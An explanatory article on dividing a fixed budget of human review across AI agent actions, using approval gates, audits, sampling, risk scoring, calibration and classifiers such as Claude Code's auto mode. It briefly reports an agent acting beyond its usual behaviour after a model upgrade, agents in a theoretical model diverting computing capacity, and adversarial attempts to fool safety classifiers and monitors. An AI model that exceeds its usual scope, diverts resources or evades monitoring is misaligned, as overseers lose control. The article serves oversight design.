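# Allocating a fixed budget of human review across thousands of AI agent decisions

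## What a review budget is and why it runs short

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages. Organisations use agents to edit files, issue refunds, order stock and pay bills. An *agent action* is a step that affects something outside the agent's own processing, such as issuing a refund but not planning one.

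In a *review*, a person examines one agent action and allows, changes or stops it, or judges it afterwards. The *review budget* is the number of reviewer minutes available in a period. A review takes minutes of skilled attention, while agents act in seconds and many can run at once, so an organisation that runs many agents can usually review only a small part of what they do.

Official guidance has largely abandoned the idea that people can check everything agents do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, stating that people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh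 and Passi, 2026) explains that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully read them.

So somebody has to choose which actions a person reviews. *Escalation* means sending an action to a person instead of letting it proceed automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary filters, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. Testing how well each filter spots risky actions would miss the main difference between them, which is that the reviewer who gets five hundred will tire and start approving actions without checking them properly. Choosing what to escalate therefore involves allocating limited attention as well as recognising risk.

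### Checking before, after and on a sample

An *approval gate* is a point where the agent must wait for a person's permission before acting. Among the kinds of safeguard catalogued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only run-time approval pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. A gate can apply to some actions and not others. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement system in which routine reorders go through without approval, but a multi-year exclusive contract waits for the procurement director, who sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files freely but by default asks before it edits one or runs a shell command.

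A gate can prevent any error that the reviewer recognises, including one that nobody could undo later. It costs reviewer minutes, and it also costs the agent's waiting time, along with the time of everyone who needs the result. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) offers a simple formula for the delay:

average time to finish = automatic processing time + (share of cases sent to a person × time the person takes to respond)

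Suppose the agent takes one minute per case, 5% of cases go to a person, and the person takes four hours to answer. The average is then 13 minutes, although 95% of cases still finish in one minute. A faster agent would barely lower that average, but sending fewer cases to a person or getting answers sooner would lower it substantially. The formula assumes a fixed response time, so it underestimates the average when a longer queue slows the answers.

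How much delay an organisation can bear depends on the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. About two thirds of the deployed systems in the survey could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches; the other five needed answers in real time, as a voice agent does in a phone call. An approval gate that adds a few minutes would therefore do little harm in most of these settings, but the survey result does not show how many could wait until morning. This matters because IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when no approver can be reached, a cautious choice that leaves actions needing approval on hold whenever reviewers are off duty.

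An *audit* happens after the action, so the agent does not wait and the reviewer can check the record when convenient. The reviewer can no longer prevent the action, only limit or repair its effects. When nothing can be repaired, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for a decision after the fact "notification rather than control". Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same point about payments and sent messages in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, arguing that a checkpoint placed after them records consent too late.

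Most agent actions may be reversible. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This favours auditing by default, with gates for the exceptions. But Claude judged each call in isolation, without seeing what the agent did next, and at 10,000 actions a day, 0.8% is still 80 a day. Actions classed as reversible can also be hard to undo in practice. Colleagues may build on a wrong edit before anyone notices it, and a customer may have already spent a mistaken refund.

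Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who looks only at an agent's finished output will not reliably catch its errors, so an auditor also needs a record of the agent's steps. The tools for keeping such records seem to be in place. Shi and DiFranzo checked which controls a reader could identify in 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and a means of recovering from a wrong action in 2. They chose the documents for their detail and could not see controls that companies keep private, so the counts reflect what the field writes about rather than how often anyone can stop an agent in practice.

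The remaining option is to check a *sample*, a limited number of the agents' actions. The reviewer time needed depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of actions, and agents don't have to wait if the sample is reviewed after they act. Sampling gives little direct protection. If one action in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain one error on average, and every error outside the sample goes through. Sampling is useful because the organisation learns how often the agents go wrong and whether they keep making the same mistake. One fault found in a sample of supplier orders may lead to a fix that prevents hundreds of others. In the procurement system of *Agent-Native Applications*, the controlling software can respond to a worrying pattern in the records by lowering the sum the agent may commit on its own, or by requiring review for every newly found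 supplier.

In practice, these methods are combined. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which agents run freely until a signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence stops them and triggers human review. All of these arrangements use the same pool of reviewer time.

### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

A company short of reviewers could simply hire more. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that hiring will not keep up, because the cost of doing work by machine is falling and the cost of checking it is not. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task *i* two costs:

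cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* combines computing power with reusable knowledge. *w* is the wage of an expert checker, *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's accumulated experience. As *K* grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate, but verification does not, because *K* does not appear in the second formula. Verification may even become more expensive, because agents now do the routine work that used to give people experience. *S* can therefore shrink, and the wages of the remaining experts may rise faster than the speed at which they work.

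A firm automates a task when the agent costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the result when verification costs less than what Catalini and colleagues call the verification budget, the most the firm will pay for safety on that task. This budget is a sum of money, while a review budget is measured in reviewer minutes. Tasks that meet both conditions make up a "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check make up a "runaway risk zone".

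An example with invented numbers shows how the second zone grows. Suppose people can affordably check 40% of all tasks and agents can cheaply do 50%, including all of that 40%. Then 10% of tasks run unchecked. If *K* doubles, agents can cheaply do every task, and the unchecked share rises to 60% even though people still check 40%.

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will deploy agents without verifying their work rather than wait for reviewers to catch up. In their model, firms decide whether to automate by comparing the agent's cost with a wage, leaving out the cost of checking. The firm saves money immediately, while the losses come later and fall partly on other people. They expect the remaining expert checking to shift from complete audits to triage and sampling. Verification budgets rise where law or regulation makes the firm pay for mistakes, as in health care or finance, and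 collapse where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak.

This is a theoretical model. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, fit none of the formulas to data, and only sketch several of the extensions, including the one about liability. Their cost to verify also covers more than the time a review takes. It includes the whole period in which an error could come to light, so a decision someone can read in ten minutes may count as almost impossible to verify if its results take five years to appear.

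The argument's most questionable claim is that computing power does not make checking cheaper, because sometimes it does. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates tasks by how far a machine can test the result. Where good tests exist, as they do for much software, the human effort per task falls, although someone still has to specify what the agent should achieve. Catalini and colleagues consider having AI check AI, but they object that a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots, so more work will look verified while the real error rate climbs. The objection is reasonable, but their model assumes the size of the effect. If machine checks turned out to be both cheap and independent of the agents' errors, the gap between the two curves would narrow.

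This also does not mean that every firm should spend more on checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a different economic model, also theoretical, in which agents may divert computing capacity to ends their owners did not choose. In that model, extra spending on verification does not necessarily leave people better off, because when all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and some of the diversion returns. A small shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still help.

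Usage data are consistent with the bottleneck argument but don't prove it. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, which could explain the drop, but experienced users may also choose to hand over the hard tasks. The allocation problem arises whether or not the economic argument holds, because with a fixed number of reviewers and a fixed time per review, doubling the number of actions halves the share they can review.

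### A company with four reviewers

In this example, where all figures are invented, a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day. *Expected harm* is the probability that an action is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong when shown them.

| Kind of action | Number a day | Share wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected harm a day | Minutes per review | Detection rate | Minutes to review all |
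|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 8,000 | 1% | $20 | $1,600 | 2 | 80% | 16,000 |
| Customer refunds | 1,950 | 3% | $200 | $11,700 | 3 | 70% | 5,850 |
| Payments to new payees | 50 | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 12 | 60% | 600 |
| All | 10,000 | | | $23,300 | | | 22,450 |

Without any review, the company loses $23,300 on an average day. It employs four reviewers with 300 useful minutes each, so its review budget is 1,200 minutes a day. Reviewing everything would take 22,450 minutes, or about 75 reviewers. The company would still lose $7,830 a day, because reviewers miss some of the errors they see. That figure assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, and that reviewers never make a *false rejection*, which is stopping a correct action.

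The kinds of action differ far more in expected harm than in review time. A routine edit carries 20 cents of expected harm, a refund $6 and a payment to a new payee $200. Edits would take up 71% of the minutes in a full review but account for only 7% of the expected harm. Reviewing an edit takes two minutes, and almost any reviewer is paid more than 20 cents for that time. Most edits will therefore go unreviewed however many people the company hires, and it will run the agents anyway. This is a small-scale case of the runaway risk zone, and it is sensible when so little is at stake.

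If the four reviewers reviewed each kind of action in proportion to its volume, they would get through about one in nineteen actions and avoid roughly $830 of loss a day. Dividing the same 1,200 minutes better would avoid several times as much, but the company has to make several decisions first. It needs to score the expected harm of each action, since two refunds are rarely equally risky, and decide which clear cases a machine can settle without a person. Then it has to work out what one review is worth, given that reviewers miss errors and sometimes stop good actions. With those values, it can divide the minutes between edits, refunds and payments, and order the queue when some actions do more harm by waiting than others. It also has to reserve some reviews for actions that look safe, or it will never find out if its scores are wrong. Finally, it has to consider each reviewer's workload,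 because the detection rates in the table are fixed, but a person on the hundredth refund of the afternoon may not catch 70% of the bad ones.

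## Scoring actions by expected harm and settling the clear ones by machine

In the example company, the $6 of expected harm per refund is only an average. A $60 refund for a parcel the warehouse has already scanned back in, with a 1% chance of being wrong, has an expected harm of 60 cents. The expected harm rises to $90 for a $900 refund to a card the customer did not pay with, if the chance of being wrong is 10%.

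### What goes into a score

A workable formula has three factors:

expected harm = probability of being wrong × cases affected before someone stops it × loss per case

The *probability* usually starts from how often past actions of the same kind proved wrong. Features of the particular action then raise or lower it. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide by Anthropic's deputy head of information security, starts with the untrusted content an agent takes in, such as outside email or web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions there. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* adds the agent's design, because when agents choose their own tools and keep a memory between sessions, their failures tend to be subtler and to cascade more than those of agents that follow a set workflow.

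Past error rates go out of date when the model changes. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to outages. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any engineer had arrived, the agent found the cause and asked another agent to write a fix, which it had never done before. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed. But error rates from the old model would have been little help in predicting this behaviour.

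The *loss per case* depends on how fully the company can undo the action. Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, but many actions are partly reversible, and a score can reflect that. If the company usually recovers 60% of a mistaken $475 refund and spends $10 doing so, it loses the remaining $190 plus the $10, for a total of $200.

The *number of cases* depends on how far an error spreads. A routine edit carries 20 cents of expected harm, but suppose it changes a price list that feeds 40 orders an hour, and a mistake usually goes unnoticed for five hours. A mistake would then cause $20 of harm on each of 200 orders, so at a 1% chance of error the expected harm is $40. An alarm that caught the mistake within half an hour would cut this to $4 without using any reviewer time. Clinton similarly points out that an agent can do a great deal in 67 days,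 the average time organisations take to contain an incident caused by an insider, according to a 2026 Ponemon Institute report he cites.

### Fixed tiers or a continuous score

Many organisations sort actions into tiers instead of calculating a number. Partnership on AI uses two levels for each factor, such as high and low stakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a finer scale, from 0 to 10, for harm done by the coding agent Claude Code. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines reach with reversibility, but a 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5, so a company that wants to multiply severity by probability must first assign a sum of money to each level.

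Staff can write tiers down, explain them to an auditor and enforce them in software, and nobody has to argue about whether a payment has a 2% or a 3% chance of being wrong. But tiers don't rank the actions within them. If refunds are "medium risk" and reviewers have time for 200 of the day's 1,950, the tier gives them no way to choose which 200.

A continuous score does help with that choice. OpenAI used one for an agent that looks for bugs in code, where each finding costs a programmer time to verify. It wanted the agent to report findings that score well on this formula:

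P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug saves $200, checking a finding costs $20, and a false alarm does another $15 of damage, mostly to the programmer's trust. A finding with a 60% chance of being correct is worth $120 − $20 − $6 = $94. At a 10% chance, the same finding is worth $20 − $20 − $13.50 = −$13.50, so the agent should not report it. Someone has to estimate each of these quantities, though, and a precise-looking result can rest on guesses.

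The two methods work well together. Tiers suit actions whose worst outcome is so bad that no one should rely on an estimate of its probability. For the large middle group, where reviewers can see only a fraction of the actions, a continuous score helps choose which ones they see.

### Testing whether the probabilities are right

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a scorer is well calibrated, one in ten of the actions it scores at 10% will prove wrong. To test this, the company groups actions by their stated probability, picks some at random from each group and has people check them carefully. The results for 2,000 refunds might look like this (the numbers are invented):

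| Stated probability of being wrong | Refunds checked | Errors expected | Errors found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 3% | 600 | 18 | 21 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 58 | 19% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 49 | 49% |

The small gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but 58 errors where the scorer predicted 30 are too many, since random variation would rarely move that count by more than about ten. The scorer's probabilities are therefore too low for the riskier refunds. A simple fix is to treat its 10% as 19% and its 30% as 49%, then test again on new refunds.

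Checkers who miss errors will make a scorer look better than it is. If they recognise only 70% of wrong refunds, there were about 83 errors, not just the 58 they found. The test also takes longer when errors are rare. With 50 payments a day to new payees and 2% of them wrong, the company would have to check every one of these payments for 20 days to find about 20 errors.

The scorer in the table is poorly calibrated but ranks refunds correctly, because the observed rate rises with the stated one. Many risk scores are only meant to rank actions. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, and cautioned that the ratings were better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. Ratings like these can order a review queue, but multiplying them by a loss in dollars would be meaningless.

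The example company's scores could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the order of the three kinds of action. If payments score three times too high and refunds three times too low, the true expected harm is $67 for a payment and $18 for a refund, so payments still come first. Edits stay last by a similar margin.

Within one kind of action, the same error causes substantial losses. Suppose 200 of the day's 1,950 refunds go to gift cards and have an expected harm of $12 each, while the other 1,750 have an expected harm of about $5.31 each. If the scorer rates the gift-card refunds at $4, a third of their true value, they drop to the bottom of the list. Reviewers with time for 200 refunds will then check only the others. At a 70% detection rate, they avoid about $740 of loss a day, compared with $1,680 if the ranking had been correct.

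If every score is three times too high, the ranking does not change, but a fixed cut-off stops working. A company that escalates refunds scored above $10 would have an average score of $18 and could send nearly all 1,950 refunds to its reviewers. They would need about 5,850 minutes to review them but have only 1,200.

### Disagreement over what is risky

A calibration test assumes that people can agree afterwards on whether an action was wrong. That is easy for a payment made twice and harder when a coding agent installs an unfamiliar software package. *Oversight Has a Capacity* examined 125 actions by coding agents, each labelled as safe, needing approval or deserving to be blocked. A guard gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated everything at or above a threshold. The study charged the guard for its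 mistakes in points:

| Correct label | Number of actions | Cost if let through | Cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Under these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total, because escalating all 42 safe actions needlessly adds 42 points, while letting through a single action that deserved blocking adds 50. The best policy would be different for ordinary traffic. If one action in a thousand deserves blocking and the rest are safe, the average penalty per action is 0.05 points for letting everything through and 1 point for escalating everything. When every action is either safe or deserves blocking, escalating all of them gives the lower penalty only if more than 2% deserve blocking.

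The study also drew a *risk-coverage curve*, which shows how errors grow as a guard settles more cases without a person. Coverage is the share of all actions that the guard lets through, and risk is the share of those that needed approval or blocking. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The guard's area was 0.374.

That figure means the guard ranked actions fairly well. Since 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, a guard that scored at random would get about 0.66, and one that ranked every action perfectly would still get about 0.30. But this guard scored some dangerous actions as low as the safest ones, so catching every dangerous action meant escalating practically every safe one too. A guard can therefore be good at choosing which actions people should review first and still be unfit to decide alone.

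Three reviewers then labelled the same 125 actions. The study measured their agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for the matches that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If they would agree on 40% of actions by chance, for example, this kappa means they agreed on about 71%.

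These reviewers were all personas played by a language model: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The study's single author decided the correct labels and deliberately chose hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised or hostile ones and 12 harmless ones that look alarming. The figure of 0.52 is therefore not an estimate of how often real reviewers would disagree about an ordinary day's actions.

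The personas differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, while the cautious and compliance-minded personas mostly agreed with each other (kappa 0.71). More data about the agent cannot settle that difference, so the company has to settle it as a matter of policy, for example by deciding how much harm to assign to a leaked customer record before scoring starts.

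### Rules, sandboxes and reversible defaults

Many actions don't need a detailed score because a machine can settle them with less work. The simplest tool is a list of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks first for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires a person's approval, and then for one that allows it. It applies the first rule that matches, so a general permission can never override a specific ban.

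Allow rules work only if they are narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends allowing a precise command, such as one that runs a program's tests. A rule that allows every command starting with the name of a programming language permits almost anything. Users write such rules anyway because they are tired of being asked for approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written allow rules, and many of those rules were this broad.

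A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which an agent can work freely but cannot reach anything outside. It limits the damage from mistakes, whereas a rule tries to prevent them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval from a person or a model. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but a second AI agent checked them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users made 3 decisions instead of 720.

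*Reversible defaults* also reduce the loss. Clinton recommends letting an agent draft emails but not send them, and removing the delete action from an agent's tools if a company fears that the agent will delete its database. The example company could have its agents schedule payments to new payees for the next morning instead of sending them at once. If an auditor noticed a mistake that afternoon, the company could cancel the payment instead of losing $10,000.

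### A worked case: Claude Code's auto mode

Rules and sandboxes handle only the actions somebody foresaw. The remaining actions can go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether each one may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes such a system. In auto mode, actions that only read information go ahead automatically, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including system commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier.

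The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, set to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning step by step before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, Claude gets an instruction to find a safer approach. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

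Anthropic measured the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and the *false negative rate*, which is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | False negatives, 52 real dangerous actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
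| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on who handles the alarms. Suppose 100 of the example company's 10,000 daily actions were dangerous, the classifier made errors at these rates, and a reviewer spent three minutes on each blocked action. The fast filter alone would stop about 93 dangerous actions and 840 harmless ones. Reviewing them would take about 2,800 minutes, and the reviewers have only 1,200. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, which would take about 370 minutes to review. The company would let ten more dangerous actions through and have most of its review time left for other work.

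The 17% is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, because it is based on 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. A request to tidy up some work, for instance, does not authorise every drastic way of doing so. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

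The newer figures are better. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, which also tested how well people do, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases designed to defeat it. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic has also added *hard denies*, a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside party. Auto mode is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and small teams.

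OpenAI's results for Codex fall in a similar range. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex checking agent refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of attacks, of several kinds, that planted instructions in material the agent read. They warn that the check does not guarantee security and offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

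*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far higher error rates. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, reach or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Among only the actions that the classifier judged, it let through 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

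Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They also ran their test in the spring, before Anthropic's improvements. Even so, their result shows that a classifier's error rate depends on the mix of cases it faces. If a tenth of a company's dangerous actions came from requests as ambiguous as those in their test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, it would be 49%. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions should therefore measure the miss rate on its own traffic, and could probably lower it by having staff write clearer instructions.

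### What is left for people

A first pass by machine gives reviewers fewer cases, and a larger share of those cases are wrong. Suppose the example company puts a classifier in front of its 1,950 refunds, about 58 of which are wrong. The classifier clears 1,750 and escalates 200, and those 200 contain 80% of the errors. About 23% of the refunds that reach a person are now wrong, compared with 3% before. Reviewing the 200 takes 600 minutes, compared with 5,850 for all 1,950.

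The refunds that remain are also harder to judge. The classifier has cleared the obviously correct ones, and if it also blocks the obviously wrong ones, reviewers see only the cases that neither rules nor a model could settle. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors across all refunds may catch a smaller share of these. If they still caught 70%, the company would catch 70% of the 80% of wrong refunds that reach them, or 56% of all wrong refunds. Better reviewers could raise that to at most 80%, because the other 12 or so errors a day never reach them.

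How many errors slip past both the agent and the classifier depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler case, in which two models judge the same claims, and looked at how often both accept a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

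share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%, the share that both accept depends on how correlated their errors are. With independent errors, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the checker misses one in twenty of the agent's mistakes. If the agent also makes every error the checker makes, both accept 5%, and the checker misses half of the agent's mistakes, although its own error rate is still 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the checker misses about a quarter of them.

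Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In auto mode, a Claude classifier checks a Claude agent, so the two may share errors. Keeping the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one way for an error to pass between them.

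Using a checker from a different developer may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation between models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and this small advantage reversed with another method. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family. On this evidence, a company should choose the most accurate checker it can get and treat a different developer as a minor bonus.

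Some errors that models share can be detected without a person. Gorbett and colleagues ask the models about each claim and its opposite, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four they accept only the false claim, so their answers look the same as if they had agreed on the true one. The example company could find errors of this second kind only by having people check some of the refunds that both the agent and the classifier had accepted.

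## What a single review is worth

Expected harm measures how much an action could cost the company, which can be far more than reviewing it would save. If a refund looks so suspicious that the company would refuse it whatever the reviewer concluded, or so safe that the company would pay it regardless, the review saves nothing. The *value of a review* is the expected loss it avoids by possibly changing the decision, before subtracting the cost of the review.

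### Information that can change a decision

The idea comes from Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, whose 1966 paper on the value of information appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard thought a measure of information based on probabilities alone could not guide decisions. Such a measure gives the same value to news of any two equally likely events, even if one is losing all your money and the other is having whale steak for supper.

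His main example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million, with all values equally likely. (Howard used plain units instead of dollars.) The best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Howard then asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number before it bids. Learning its own cost would add only about $10,000 to the expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add about $281,000.

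Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid is only twice as uncertain. A company that knows the rival's bid can bid just below it when the price is high enough and stay out otherwise, while knowing its own cost only lets it adjust a bid that may still lose.

Howard used the value of the clairvoyant's perfect knowledge as an upper limit on what any real investigation could be worth. For an action that the company would otherwise allow, a perfect reviewer would save the expected harm. The average refund has an expected harm of $6, so reviewing it is worth at most $6.

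### Allowing or blocking one action

Real reviewers miss errors and stop good actions, so the value of their reviews is lower. Working it out takes five quantities besides the probability *p* that the action is wrong:

- *L*, the loss from allowing a wrong action
- *B*, the loss from blocking a right one
- *d*, the detection rate
- *f*, the false rejection rate, which is the share of right actions that the reviewer flags as wrong
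- *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay

Without a review, the company can choose between two expected losses:

loss from allowing = *p* × *L*

loss from blocking = (1 − *p*) × *B*

Blocking is cheaper when *p* is above *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the company asks a reviewer and follows the answer, it still pays for missed errors and false rejections:

loss from following the reviewer = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

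The value of the review is the smaller of the first two losses minus the third, or zero if that difference is negative. Subtracting *c* gives the net value.

Suppose that allowing a wrong action costs $100, blocking a right one costs $20, and a reviewer flags 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. Without a review, blocking is cheaper on average when the probability that the action is wrong exceeds 20/120, or 1/6. At a 10% chance of error, allowing the action costs $10 on average and blocking it costs $18, so the company would allow it. Following the reviewer's judgment would cost an average of $2 from missed errors and $0.90 from false rejections. The review therefore cuts the expected loss from $10 to $2.90, which makes it worth $7.10.

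| Chance of error | Best choice without review | Expected loss without review | Expected loss from following the reviewer | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Allow | $0.10 | $1.02 | $0 |
| 2% | Allow | $2.00 | $1.38 | $0.62 |
| 10% | Allow | $10.00 | $2.90 | $7.10 |
| 16.7% | Either | $16.67 | $4.17 | $12.50 |
| 30% | Block | $14.00 | $6.70 | $7.30 |
| 50% | Block | $10.00 | $10.50 | $0 |

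At a 0.1% chance of error, a review has no value even if it is free. Among 100,000 such actions, 100 are wrong and the reviewer flags 80 of them, but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of error only to 1.6%, well below 1/6, so the company should still allow the action. In practice, few companies would ask for a verdict and then ignore it, and following it raises the expected loss from 10 cents to $1.02 per action.

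At a 50% chance of error, the company would block the action. A reviewer's approval lowers the chance to about 17.4%, still slightly above 1/6, so the company should block it anyway. With this reviewer, only actions with an error chance between about 1.2% and 49% are worth reviewing.

For actions that the company would otherwise allow, the condition can be written as a ratio. A review has value only if

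*d* / *f* > (1 − *p*) × *B* / (*p* × *L*)

This reviewer flags 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 16. The required ratio is 1.8 when the chance of error is 10%, but about 200 when it is 0.1%. To reach 200 while still catching 80% of wrong actions, the reviewer would have to flag at most 0.4% of right ones.

Rare errors can still justify a review if they cost enough. If the loss from a wrong action were $10,000 instead of $100, a review by the same reviewer would be worth about $7 at a 0.1% chance of error.

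The cost of the review narrows the range further. If the reviewer's time costs $3 and the delay $1, the review at 10% has a net value of $3.10, and only actions between about 6% and 38% are worth reviewing. A company with a fixed budget has already paid for the reviewer's time, so the cost of using it on one review is the value of the other reviews it could have gone to.

For an audit after the action, suppose reversing a wrong action recovers only $30 of the $100, and reversing a right one still costs $20. At a 10% chance of error, the audit is worth $1.50 instead of $7.10.

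In the example company, reviewers never block a correct action, so a review is worth the expected harm multiplied by the detection rate. This is 16 cents for a routine edit, $4.20 for a refund and $120 for a payment to a new payee. If reviewers also flagged 5% of correct edits, and blocking a correct edit cost $5 in rework, reviewing an average edit would be worth nothing. This is because a flagged edit would have about a 14% chance of being wrong, up from 1% before review, and blocking it would save money only if that chance were above 20%.

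### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any number of possible actions. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define *boundary regret* as the loss from keeping the machine's choice after hearing the person's answer. It is zero if the machine's choice is still the best one given that answer. They proved that the value of consulting a person equals the expected boundary regret, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

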